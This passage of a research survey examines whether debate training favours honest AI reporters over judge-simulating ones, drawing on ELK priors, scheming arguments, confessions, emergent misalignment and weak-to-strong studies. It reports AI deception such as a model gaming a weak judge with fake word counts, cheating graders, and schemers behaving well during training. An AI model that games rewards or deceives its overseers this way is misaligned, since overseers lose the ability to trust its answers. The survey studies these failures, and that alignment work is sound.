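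The method can at best make honest reporting as simple as the alternative. Training could always make the heads agree by copying one into the other, so Christiano expected the method to save at most as much complexity as the honest head adds. Redrawing a world model until it passes would also be far too slow if done literally. He hoped that gradient descent could approximate it by updating the two stages in alternation, much as people train generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to produce images and another learns to detect fakes.

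### Breaking the tie with a more careful labeller

To favour the honest head, Christiano added a second, more careful source of labels. In the simple process, a person answers the question. The careful process also uses camera records, answers from many people and help from AI systems. Trainers run the agreement test on a small data set of only questions that the simple process gets right. A larger set adds questions where the careful process has shown the simple answer to be wrong, perhaps one for every ten questions in the small set. The first head has to predict the labels in the larger set.

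Each head can now be honest (10,000 bits), simulate the simple labeller (1,000 bits) or simulate the careful labeller (2,000 bits). The first head can't simulate the simple labeller, because it would get the corrected cases wrong. The table shows the remaining combinations, counting two identical heads once.

| First head | Second head | Cost of heads | Refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Simulates simple labeller | 11,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 1,000 |
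| Honest | Simulates careful labeller | 12,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | *N* + 10,000 |
| Simulates careful labeller | Simulates careful labeller | 2,000 | 0 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Simulates careful labeller | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Simulates careful labeller | Simulates simple labeller | at least 2,000 | at most 1,000 | at least *N* + 1,000 |

The pair with an honest first head has a 1,000-bit advantage over the pair of careful simulators, but about 300 wrong verdicts from the judge could erase it if a policy can predict them.

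Christiano called the assumptions "somewhat-heroic". The small data set has to be rich enough for agreement on it to offset all 10,000 bits. The careful labels have to match the honest answers wherever the simple labels fail. The two simulators in the last row have to agree so easily that their agreement offsets no more than 1,000 bits. If it offset 1,500, that pair's total could be as low as *N* + 500 bits, and training would favour the dishonest model.

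The careful labeller must also take more bits to simulate than the simple one. Christiano expected this mainly because careful labelling would use AI assistants about as capable as the model under training. A model can't easily contain a copy of something its own size, so it would have to work out the result of a game among its peers, such as debate, in some other way. He hoped this would take more bits, but his biggest worry was that simulating the simple labeller might need equally complicated tricks.

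### Two attacks on the two-stage prior

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger looks for ways a dishonest model could exploit the complexity refund. He points out that the agreement test is only one possible test. The prior gives this refund for passing any test that random world models rarely pass. A model can therefore choose its own test, although describing that test adds to the model's complexity.

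One rival is a simulator with the test "given part of a training input, predict the rest of it". The test is short to describe, and a random world model almost never passes it, so the refund could cover much of the world model. The honest model can add the same test and get the same refund. But a world model that predicts the training data well must contain a lot of information about how people use language, so it is no longer surprising when the two heads agree. Suppose the prediction test alone settles 9,000 of the 10,000 bits of language. The agreement test then refunds only 1,000 bits. After that refund, the honest model's heads take 10,000 bits and the simulator's take 1,000, which restores the original gap.

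Hubinger thought this attack was probably the most damaging to the original proposal. It works because the test uses the training data, which lets information about the data into the prior without a complexity penalty. He proposed running the test on every possible input instead. Nobody can predict the second half of an arbitrary input from the first, so a rival would have to limit its test to realistic inputs. Describing which inputs are realistic might take about as many bits as the world model.

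The repair allows a different attack. People can't answer every conceivable question, and the honest head shouldn't have to agree with them when they don't understand, so the test becomes "the heads agree, or the person would not understand the question". A random model can easily pass by describing a world in which people understand nothing, whom Hubinger described as having rocks for brains. Training wouldn't select such a model, because it would fit the data badly. But the number of bits recovered depends on how many random models pass the test before the training data are taken into account. If one random world in a thousand contains such people, the test recovers at most ten bits instead of 10,000, and the honest model takes about *N* + 10,990 bits to specify.

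He thought this was basically fatal to the repaired version. A designer could avoid the problem by requiring agreement only on a list of basic facts that everyone knows, provided the list doesn't refer to the model's own description of people. He thought this might not be very difficult. But he also found other problems. For example, a world model could pass more easily by containing only people who never get into situations that are hard to model, such as living for a million years. None of this rules out another prior that would favour honesty, and he ended the work fairly optimistic about searching for new training methods.

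### Counting gates

A later proposal, the circuit distillation prior, goes back to penalising reporters. The penalty starts with the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes the reporter's answers. Circuits can't loop, so each extra step of computation needs more gates, and the count also penalises computation time. The prior then subtracts the size of the smallest predictor that would still let the reporter answer every training question correctly.

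The bonus improves on the penalty for working with many predictors. A translator does almost none of the work of finding answers, so it needs the whole predictor. A simulator needs only the part that models people. Training therefore prefers the translator when

gates in translator < gates in simulator + gates in the predictor outside its model of people

Suppose, with invented figures, that the predictor has 1,000,000 gates, 200,000 of which model people. The translator has 1,200,000 gates and the simulator has 500,000, so the simulator would win on size alone. The bonus subtracts 1,000,000 from the translator's size and 200,000 from the simulator's, which leaves scores of 200,000 and 300,000. The translator now wins because its score is lower. A translator with 1,400,000 gates would score 400,000 and lose.

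Storing a description of the predictor no longer helps the simulator, because each gate it checks adds at least one gate to its own size and only one to its bonus. A more efficient check might confirm many gates by testing a few results. The check would have to use fewer gates than the part of the predictor it identifies, but take more bits to describe as a program. The proposers think this combination is unlikely but could not rule it out. Even then, the translator would keep an advantage equal to the size of the check. The strict benefit they claim is that, under their assumptions, the bonus always helps the translator, though it may not help enough.

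They were less hopeful about consistency checks, because a simulator can answer as a person would where people know the answer, and make up a single consistent world for everything else. They also left aside how to implement the prior. One starting point would be to compress the predictor into a smaller network while keeping the reporter's answers correct, which would create a second training problem inside the first.

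### Cross-examination as a cost

These proposals all concern a reporter that answers alone. In debate, an opponent attacks each answer, and predicting the outcome might take enough computation to act as a penalty. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar idea when contestants suggested that AI assistants could help people produce better labels. Its human simulator already predicted people who had help from AI systems, which were themselves trained by people with AI help, and so on. Such a simulator might be too slow or complex, or might always give the right answer. But the Center thought that showing this would take a new argument, including a reason why the complexity would affect the training score.

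A cross-examiner can reduce the judge's work. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), one debater, Alice, writes out the result of every gate in the circuit that checks a claim, and the other, Bob, either accepts the record or points to an error. For a circuit of *m* gates, the judge reads about log *m* + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates if the logarithm is to base 2. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* studies a version for computations that involve chance. At each step, Alice states how likely the next bit is to be 1, and Bob either lets the computation continue or stops it to dispute her estimate. The debaters carry out the whole computation, and the judge does only a small part of the work.

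In these settings, as in the debate over prime numbers, Bob can find any false step and the judge can check it. Even a simulator would therefore tell the truth, so no penalty is needed for honest reporting.

A penalty on running time or gate count matters when the judge can still be wrong after hearing the opponent, because a simulator then has to forecast how the judge will react to each possible attack and reply. If it considers ten possible statements at each turn, looking three turns ahead means following 1,000 exchanges, and looking six turns ahead means a million. The instructions are the same length in both cases, so the simplicity prior doesn't reflect the difference, but the penalty would.

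But an honest reporter also looks ahead to choose the best argument for its answer. If both debaters search in the same way, the simulator searches for arguments for each answer it might give, while the honest reporter searches only for the answer it believes. On a yes-or-no question, the simulator therefore does about twice as much searching. The honest reporter also has to translate its internal concepts into ours, and if the two are very different, that extra work could cancel its advantage. A heavy penalty on computation time would discourage both from arguing carefully, and a trained simulator might replace most of its search with quick rules learned from earlier debates.

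The debate's rules also affect how much a simulator must predict. Under the prover-estimator protocol, the estimator's winning reply may depend in a complicated way on the prover's strategy. Under the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, honest and correct play is the best strategy on each question whatever the opponent does, and the paper argues that training finds such dominant strategies much more reliably. A simulator would no longer need to predict its opponent, so it would avoid the extra computation that might have counted against it. But to win, it would have to break each claim down correctly, which takes much of the knowledge that an honest reporter uses. The guarantee that honest play is best still treats human judgment as a black box, and the paper concludes that theorists must relax this assumption to make further progress.

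Any added penalty also has to be small compared with the reward for honesty, which can be tiny. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* allows each debater in its proof to fall slightly short of its best possible reward. Rearranging the proof's inequalities shows that when the honest prover is guaranteed 1/256 of a unit per question, a shortfall of 0.0001 for each debater allows dishonest answers on about 5% of questions. Even a computation penalty of that size could therefore change which policy earns the most reward.

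### Work since 2025

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalise the problem with causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's information, decisions and rewards affect one another. They prove that, under certain circumstances, correct feedback during training gives an agent an incentive to answer honestly. A simulator also gets the maximum reward when the feedback is correct, so the incentive alone doesn't determine which of the two policies training will produce.

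*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is closer to Christiano's two labelling processes. Trainers tell a language model how good the oversight is in each training case, from poor to strong. At deployment, they ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, hoping to draw out knowledge that no actual evaluator could check. In its 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center discussed a similar idea, in which trainers tag each label with how good the labeller's judgment is. It objected that the simplest way to fit such data may be to model how each tag was produced. A tag for a quality of judgment that never occurred in training would then have no sensible meaning for the model, and the most likely explanation for it might be an accident.

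OpenAI researchers have more directly tested the intuition that honesty is easier. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow each answer with a confession, a second output rewarded only for honesty. The model keeps the reward for its first answer even if it confesses to cheating. The researchers argue that telling the truth takes less effort than making up an elaborate lie, so honesty should be the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

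Their example is a programming task in which a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the model earns more reward by cheating. Lying about the cheat afterwards might also work half the time, but an honest confession is easy to verify because it can point to the cheat. If the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

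In one experiment, the model wrote letters in which each sentence had to contain a set number of words. A deliberately weak judge, which was poor at counting, graded both the letters and the confessions. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing violations in the letters, while the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. The reward for honesty thus still worked with a judge that the model had learned to fool on the main task. But the model could see the evidence, and the judge could check an admission by counting the words in one sentence.

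A debater could give a similar report after each debate, naming the answer it believed while keeping any reward for winning. That would remove its reason to lie in the report. The report would be harder to verify, because a debater that wins with an obfuscated argument can't show where the flaw is.

The first commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues argued that the method would not extend to the cases that ELK is about. If a model has done something wrong that people would struggle to notice, and it writes its confession by predicting what a person would say about the result, it will report that nothing is wrong. Checking that report is as hard as checking the original work. The commenter expected confessions to help as long as models are bad at predicting which falsehoods they can get away with.

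Another commenter thought that language models might resist this failure, because training mostly strengthens characters the model has already learned to imitate from text. If an honest character became strong enough early on, a few mistaken rewards would not matter. A third replied that this works for random errors, but that under a consistent bias towards what a person would say, the honest character could survive only if it started with more weight.

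## Whether gradient descent finds the shortest policy

An honest character that starts with more weight than its rivals may survive a biased judge, but so far those starting weights have only been calculated on paper, by counting bits. A real debater is a neural network trained by gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to weight policies by 2^(−*L*). Researchers have found a strong preference for simple functions in small networks, but their measure of simplicity was not quite program length. Those networks also started from random parameters, which a debater probably would not.

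### Simple functions in small networks

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis set out the idea in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others, so a training process that searches among settings is more likely to land on a function that has many. To argue that these functions are simple, they use a result from the theory of description length. If a map is simple and favours some outputs over others, the upper limit on an output's probability falls exponentially as the output gets more complex. The result does not prove that any particular map has such a bias, so researchers had to measure it.

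Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured it on functions small enough to write out in full. Each function maps seven binary digits to one, so a table of 128 outputs describes it completely, and there are 2^128 such functions. The researchers drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They estimated each function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which gives its table of outputs a low score if the table has many repeated pieces. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, much as the simplicity prior assumes.

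The strength of the bias toward simple functions matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit also halves any one function's probability, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly even spread across levels of complexity when they drew the weights from a narrow range. When they made the range eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The network still mostly produced complex functions, because there are so many more of them.

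They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training answers perfectly, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test. The narrow-range networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, and the function they found most often was typically simpler than the target. The wide-range networks typically settled on functions more complex than the target and made more errors. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

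Gradient descent seems to get most of this bias from the map. Trained networks reach each function roughly as often as random draws would if we kept only the draws that fit the training data. Drawing this way is equivalent to the idealised learner behind the selection rule, limited to policies that make no training errors, so the rule roughly describes how these small networks learn.

A debate policy is very different from the seven-bit functions in the experiment. Any of those functions can be written out in 128 bits, so their shortest descriptions can't differ in length by much more than that. In Christiano's count, the judge simulator's advantage was 9,000 bits in a program of a trillion bits. A debater that reads 1,000 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,700 possible inputs, so nobody could write out its table or estimate its probability by random sampling.

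The Lempel-Ziv measure also scores a program's outputs, not the program itself. A short program that does a lot of computation can print a table that looks random. The recipe for obfuscated arguments is a program like this, and so is a simulator that searches through possible attacks and replies. These policies count as simple by description length because their instructions are short, but the experiment doesn't show that networks favour policies with short instructions. A network can perform only a limited number of steps for each word it produces, so it may favour policies that are both short and quick to run.

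Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why networks generalise at all, when so many bad functions fit the training data, from the question of why some networks that generalise do so better than others. They say the second is typically not well understood, and their experiments address only the first. The experiments help explain why training avoids bad functions, such as a debater that memorises the verdict on each training question. The honest reporter and the judge simulator have both learned rules that work on new questions, so the question of which one training finds is closer to the second.

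### Distance from the starting weights

Buhl and colleagues imagine starting debate training with a language model that has already learned to predict text. For such a model, the cost of a policy depends on how far training has to move the weights. Christiano models gradient descent this way in his proposal for a two-stage prior. He treats it as fitting the data while paying a penalty for the squared distance from the starting weights. That penalty is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on the starting weights, which gives a cost in bits:

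cost ≈ 0.72 × (*d* ÷ *σ*)²

Here *d* is the distance the weights move and *σ* is the width of the bell curve. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weights must move 30*σ* to turn the starting model into an honest reporter and 20*σ* to turn it into a judge simulator. The honest reporter then takes about 649 bits to describe and the simulator about 289, so the simulator is 360 bits shorter. Because the distance is squared, doubling it quadruples the number of bits.

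The formula treats every direction as equally easy to move in, which is unlikely to be true of a real network. But it shows why learning the same policy can take a small change in weights from one starting point and a large change from another. A model trained only on protein measurements would have no representation of people, so a judge simulator would be far from its starting weights.

Pretraining on human text puts a model of human speakers into the starting weights, so the judge simulator needs little more than Christiano's short pointer. Pretraining also gives an honest debater much of what it needs to persuade.

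The same text gives the model a habit of producing truthful-sounding answers, because people who write about aircraft or chemistry mostly write what they believe. The model therefore needs little further training to answer as a well-informed writer would. On the Concorde question, that policy gives the same answer as honest reporting. The model probably starts out answering that the flight was commercial, and training would have to change the weights to make it answer anything else. On a question about proteins that no writer has settled, the habit produces the textbook answer and does little to make honest reporting easier to learn.

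Some evidence suggests that a model's starting weights still influence its answers after further training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained language models on narrow sets of mostly harmful answers, such as risky financial advice, and then scored their replies to unrelated questions for harmlessness. On 1,414 everyday questions, the scores of three of the five models they compared had a statistically significant positive correlation with the original pretrained model's scores, and the average correlation across all five was 0.30. The researchers could also predict 20 to 50% of the variation in the final scores from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training began. The starting weights therefore mattered, but most of the variation came from other sources.

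Their results also suggest that a model can lose a good habit even when training doesn't reward losing it. They took chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. The downvoted answers did more damage, but even the upvoted ones made the models behave worse on unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that new training can overwrite what a model learned from earlier safety training. Debate training might similarly weaken a habit of truthful answering that the reward doesn't reinforce.

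### What training gets to try

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model happens to produce. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a debater has two ways of playing and uses the better-rewarded one in a fraction *p* of its debates. In the most basic form of reinforcement learning, the expected change in the odds (on a logarithmic scale) after each debate is proportional to

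*p* × (1 − *p*) × *g*

where *g* is the extra reward that the better way earns. When *p* is one in 1,000, the change is only about 1/250 of what it would be at one half. A policy that starts at one debate in 1,000 therefore takes about nine times as long to reach half of all debates as one that starts at one in 100. Under the selection rule, the rarer policy would need only about 1.5 times as much evidence, because it is only about 3.3 bits further behind.

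The starting frequency of a behaviour can favour honesty or dishonesty. If the pretrained model almost always gives true answers, training will rarely have a winning falsehood to reinforce. But the models Carro and colleagues tested often switched sides without training when told about a judge's outlook, so playing to the judge may not be rare. An honest debater may also need an unusual argument to win. If a winning defence takes five successive moves, each of which the model makes one time in ten, it will appear about once in 100,000 debates, and the honest answer will keep losing until it does.

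The reward for a given way of playing also depends on the opponent. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski shows that honest play is an equilibrium of his game but that there may be others. Suppose that for any statement, some false reply can fool the judge at first. A true refutation is safe against an honest opponent, who will concede. But against an opponent that uses false replies, it earns one point and then loses two whenever the false reply works. If that happens with probability *q*, refuting earns an average of 1 − 2*q* points, ignoring later turns. When *q* is 0.6, a debater does better by conceding even if it is right.

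Honest debaters concede early because they have nothing to dispute, so someone reading short transcripts could not easily tell an honest pair from a pair that had merely learned to avoid being answered. Short debates also give debaters little practice at the later moves, where they would learn to expose false objections.

The judge's early feedback may not push towards honesty either. In the debate over prime numbers, Alice supports her total by splitting it into two smaller counts. Early in training, neither debater's numbers are reliable, so a judge who votes for the more likely answer has no more reason to believe the smaller counts than the total. Splitting therefore doesn't help Alice, and the judge picks whichever total seemed more plausible beforehand. This feedback teaches the debaters to simulate the judge and say what will sound plausible. Much later, if the first speaker is nearly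 always right, a judge may simply believe the first speaker, and supporting detail again makes no difference.

One remedy is to start with debates short enough for the judge to settle unaided, then gradually lengthen them. At each length, the judge assumes that the speaker of an unchallenged statement could have defended it in a slightly shorter debate. This assumption is wrong at the start of training and only roughly right at the end, so it is unclear how far the judge can rely on it. Small networks can also fail to learn the game at all, as Guan and Hou's estimator and prover models did.

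### A safety case built on exploration

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, needs evidence that a pair of models could come close to the best joint play with realistic computing power, that training has settled into a stable state, and that this state is close to the best one overall. Buhl and colleagues make no claim about which policy is simplest. The argument that the stable state is close to the best one is weak. Known algorithms can quickly find the equilibrium of a leader-and-follower game when all its payoffs fit in a table, but debate has far too many possible moves for that. Training might also take a very long time to find good play, because what a model has learned from many examples can be hard to turn into a step-by-step argument.

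Buhl and colleagues guess that the main danger is a model that avoids trying strategies it doesn't want training to reinforce. They ask for an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model is not giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. This could come from drawing many answers from a trusted model and treating the best score as a lower bound on what further exploration should find. Or one could freeze Alice's policy and keep training Bob against it. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't neglecting better moves. They do not yet know how to get a reliable guarantee and call this a major gap.

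A guarantee of this kind would make simplicity matter less. Training could not settle on a policy merely because it was short or close to the starting weights if another policy earned clearly more reward. The safety case also does not rely on how the model behaves on unchecked questions, because after deployment every answer still goes through debate and the developer retrains the model at regular intervals.

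Simplicity still matters when two policies earn the same reward, since an exploration guarantee cannot separate them. Buhl and colleagues can tolerate this because they count a system as honest when its answers are correct, and a policy that simulates the judge gives correct answers when the judge is right. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, thorough exploration makes matters worse by helping the debaters find them. Buhl and colleagues accept that more exploration may not improve outcomes when the reward is bad. They expect random errors to cancel out during training and think that getting good enough human judgments will be among the hardest parts of their case. Their argument therefore depends more on the judge than one that expects training to favor honesty because it is simpler.

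### Do many rivals outweigh one honest policy?

Arguments about what networks will learn have been tested harder in a dispute about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training to serve some other goal later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses the argument that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer, because many different goals could lead a system to scheme, whereas a well-behaved system needs a fairly specific one. The equivalent worry for debate is that there may be one way to report a belief but many ways to please a judge. A policy could predict this judge, a more careful judge, the average judge, or the people who trained the judge, and still match the honest reporter on every training question.

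Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that a parallel argument leads to a false conclusion. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong, so by counting we should expect the network to fail on new problems, yet such networks learn to generalise. The Boolean experiments support the same point, since the random learner gives equal weight to every function that fits and performs at chance, while trained networks do far better.

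Giving equal weight to each possibility isn't a well-defined procedure. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of picking a random chord of a circle, where different reasonable methods give different probabilities. Someone counting debate policies could likewise count distinct sets of answers, programs or weight settings, and get different totals.

The addition example does not rule out the judge simulator, however. Unlike a network that memorises 992 sums, a simulator has learned a general rule, so it will keep winning debates on new questions. Several readers of the essay also pointed out that counting arguments are reasonable if each possibility is weighted properly. A function with a short description leaves more bits free to take any value, so more parameter settings produce it, which makes the counting argument equivalent to the simplicity argument.

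Because each extra bit of length halves a policy's weight, even large numbers of longer rivals add little. Suppose the shortest simulator has two variants that are one bit longer, four that are two bits longer, and so on up to about a million that are 20 bits longer. The variants at each length together weigh as much as the shortest simulator, so the whole group weighs 21 times as much as it does, which is equivalent to making it about 4.4 bits shorter. If the honest policy were 70 bits shorter than the shortest simulator, it would still easily outweigh the group, but if the two were the same length, the group would outweigh the honest policy.

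Belrose and Pope also object to how people use the word "simple". If it means "short in a language that gives short descriptions to likely outcomes", then calling a policy simple only repeats that it is likely, and our feeling that one sentence is shorter than another is no evidence about networks. They are criticizing arguments for scheming, but the objection applies equally to the five-step case for honest debaters and to Christiano's figures of 10,000 and 1,000 bits.

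Belrose and Pope suggest looking at the biases that networks actually have, and two of their examples bear on debate. One is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to learn. This counts against the belief-first liar, which reasons in several steps. The other is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. An honest reporter gives every judge the same answer, whereas a simulator must reverse its answer in response to small clues about what a judge believes. If trainers used many judges with different misconceptions, this bias would favour honesty. With a single fixed judge, as in the Google DeepMind experiment, the simulator has no such clues to respond to, so the bias doesn't count against it. Belrose and Pope make these points only briefly and promise a fuller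 treatment elsewhere.

A reader of their essay described a case where a small amount of data settled an ambiguity. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Moving the coin to a random spot in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin. In a debate, the judge's approval corresponds to the right end of the level and the truth to the coin. Trainers would separate the two by including some questions where they know the judge would accept a falsehood, and rewarding the truth on those questions. If debaters behaved like the game-playing agent, making a few percent of the training questions like this might be enough. But the trainers can include only questions they can answer themselves, and a policy that predicts the trainers' answers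 would get all of those right too.

Carlsmith also asks which well-rewarded policy is nearest to the network's current state. He compares the problem to a neighbourhood with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese even if a typical restaurant of either kind is equally far away. A large family of judge-pleasing policies could have the same advantage over a single honest one. But he also argues that a trained network is probably a tangle of habits, without a separate goal that training could rewrite in one step. If earlier training has shaped all those habits towards honest answers, making the network predict the judge instead would take many changes.

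Gradient descent can make those changes only if each small step increases reward. Carlsmith's main doubt about stories in which training turns a well-behaved model into a schemer is whether each step would. Training can probably produce a judge simulator more easily than a schemer, because a mostly honest debater gains a little reward from each of the judge's misconceptions that it learns to go along with, without first needing a long-term plan.

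Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning a schemer has to do counts against it more than any simplicity of its goal helps it, though he suspects both effects may be negligible. He adds that they might matter most early in training, when a model has little capacity to spare. Among debaters, mainly the belief-first liar has to do this extra reasoning, since an honest debater also needs to anticipate the judge's reactions.

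### Measuring which policy is easier to learn

Researchers can test which of two policies is easier to learn by training a network to adopt each one. The best-developed example concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model trained on narrowly bad answers starts to behave badly in general. In the original experiment, a model trained to write insecure code gave harmful replies to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed beforehand found the result highly unexpected, so expert intuition was a poor guide to what the network would learn. Some of the model's replies were incoherent, and Turner, Soligo and colleagues helped to address this by making cleaner training sets on other subjects, such as risky financial advice.

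Two policies fit the financial data equally well. The narrow one gives bad advice about money and behaves normally otherwise, and the general one gives bad advice about everything. The general policy takes fewer words to describe because the narrow one needs an extra condition. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and co-workers showed in 2026 that the general policy is also much easier for a network to reach, judged by efficiency and stability. The policy with the shorter description was therefore the easier one to learn in this case, perhaps because a pretrained model already has a general concept of harmful behaviour that training can strengthen in one go.

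The table lists three ways to measure how easy a policy is to learn. Each compares two versions of a model that perform equally well on the training task.

| Measure | How to take it | The easier policy |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Count the training examples each version needs to reach a given score | Needs fewer |
| Size of weight change | Measure how far each version has moved from the shared starting weights at equal loss | Has moved less |
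| Stability | Add random noise to the weights, or continue ordinary training, and watch the loss and the behaviour | Loses less and stays as it is |

In the formula, the number of bits is proportional to the square of the size of the weight change, so a policy that needs a 25% larger change than another takes 56% more bits. This holds for any value of *σ*, because *σ* cancels out of the ratio.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on the risky financial advice and varied the schedule that sets the size of each training step. In some runs they raised the step size again partway through so that the model might escape one solution and settle in another. They looked for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but behaved better on unrelated questions. The differences were small and shrank as they collected more answers. All the runs may have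 reached the same solution, or different solutions that were all broadly misaligned. The test used one model and one data set, so it shows only that the narrow policy was hard to reach by this method.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how easily such measurements can mislead. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost at once, largely because the responses in the training data differed in length. Once the lengths matched, models could go back and forth between bad and good behaviour. A researcher measuring how quickly a model learns a policy could similarly mistake a preference for short answers for a preference for honesty.

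Researchers could test this on debaters without a new theory. They would start with a pretrained model and two groups of questions. In the first group, the judge reaches the answer the model believes. In the second, the judge reaches a different answer because of a known misconception, like those in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Two copies of the model would then go through ordinary debate training on the first group, where honest reporting and judge simulation earn the same reward. On some questions from the second group, one copy would also get a small extra reward for the answer the model gave before training, and the other for the answer the judge will accept.

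When both copies win equally often on the first group, the researcher compares them on the three measures. The researcher also removes the extra reward and continues the debates on the first group, to see whether either copy drifts towards the other's policy. The second group should include questions that neither copy has trained on, to check that each has learned a policy rather than a list of answers.

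In this comparison, the honest and judge-pleasing statements should have the same average length. A third copy should train for just as long on neutral material, because the chemistry experiment suggests that some change comes from further training of any kind. Some questions should concern facts that the model learned from data but no person has written down, such as the results of private measurements. Otherwise, a copy that reports what a well-informed writer would say could pass for one that reports its own beliefs.

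Even a clear result would not show which policies training tries without the extra reward, because that reward directs each copy towards a policy it might never have found on its own. The researcher can estimate this before training by sampling several thousand debates from the pretrained model and counting how often it defends what it believes, how often it defends what the judge will accept, and how often each approach wins.

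## Which policy trained models have learned

No published study appears to have run that comparison on trained debaters. Researchers have run parts of it on models that learn from a weaker supervisor, on untrained debaters, and on trained debaters whose beliefs nobody measured.

A full test would need questions on which the model and its supervisor disagree and for which training rewarded neither answer. To tell a judge simulator from a belief-first liar, researchers would also have to find out whether the model used its belief to produce the answer.

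### Students that copy a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models to supervise much larger ones. They worked at OpenAI, and one of their concerns was the human simulator. Their method had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label a fresh set of questions.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
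3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score, the ceiling, stands for everything the larger model knows about the task.

They then worked out how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student had recovered:

(student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that perfectly imitated its supervisor would recover none of it. This test is harder on honesty than one where honesty and imitation earn equal marks, because the student loses marks whenever it correctly answers a question its supervisor got wrong.

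On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when the student and supervisor were closer in size. On the third task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%. Results on that task can't distinguish honest reporting from simulating people, because the correct answer is a human judgment.

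A student that falls short of the ceiling may have copied its supervisor's mistakes or made its own, so Burns and colleagues counted how often the student and its supervisor gave the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. Their students often agreed noticeably more than that. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100, and its student repeats 65 of those answers, corrects 15 of the 30 wrong ones and copies the other 15. The student is right on 80 questions and agrees with its supervisor on 80, ten more than a perfect student would. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity for imitation.

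The amount of training mattered too. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within one pass through the training set. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained this way should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly. The selection rule implies the same outcome. If the supervisor mislabels 20% of the examples and a rival policy can predict every mistake, an honest student loses about 0.66 bits per example, so a 2,000-bit head start lasts for about 3,000 examples. On the language questions, stopping at the most accurate point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but trainers need the true answers to find that point.

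A student can also beat its supervisor without reporting anything it already knew. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, a 2026 analysis of linear regression (fitting a weighted sum to data), the student inherits the supervisor's error in full in the part of the problem it learns, and filters out much of the random variation elsewhere. If language models behave similarly, a student would improve on a supervisor who makes random mistakes but inherit a consistent misconception. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which a small network draws on what it learned in pretraining, but the analysis assumes that the network already has this knowledge.

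Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the labels contradict them. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer mistakes. Smaller students did slightly worse with the term. In debate, the equivalent might be a small reward for defending the answer the model gave beforehand. Like the confidence term, it would strengthen the model's mistaken beliefs along with its correct ones.

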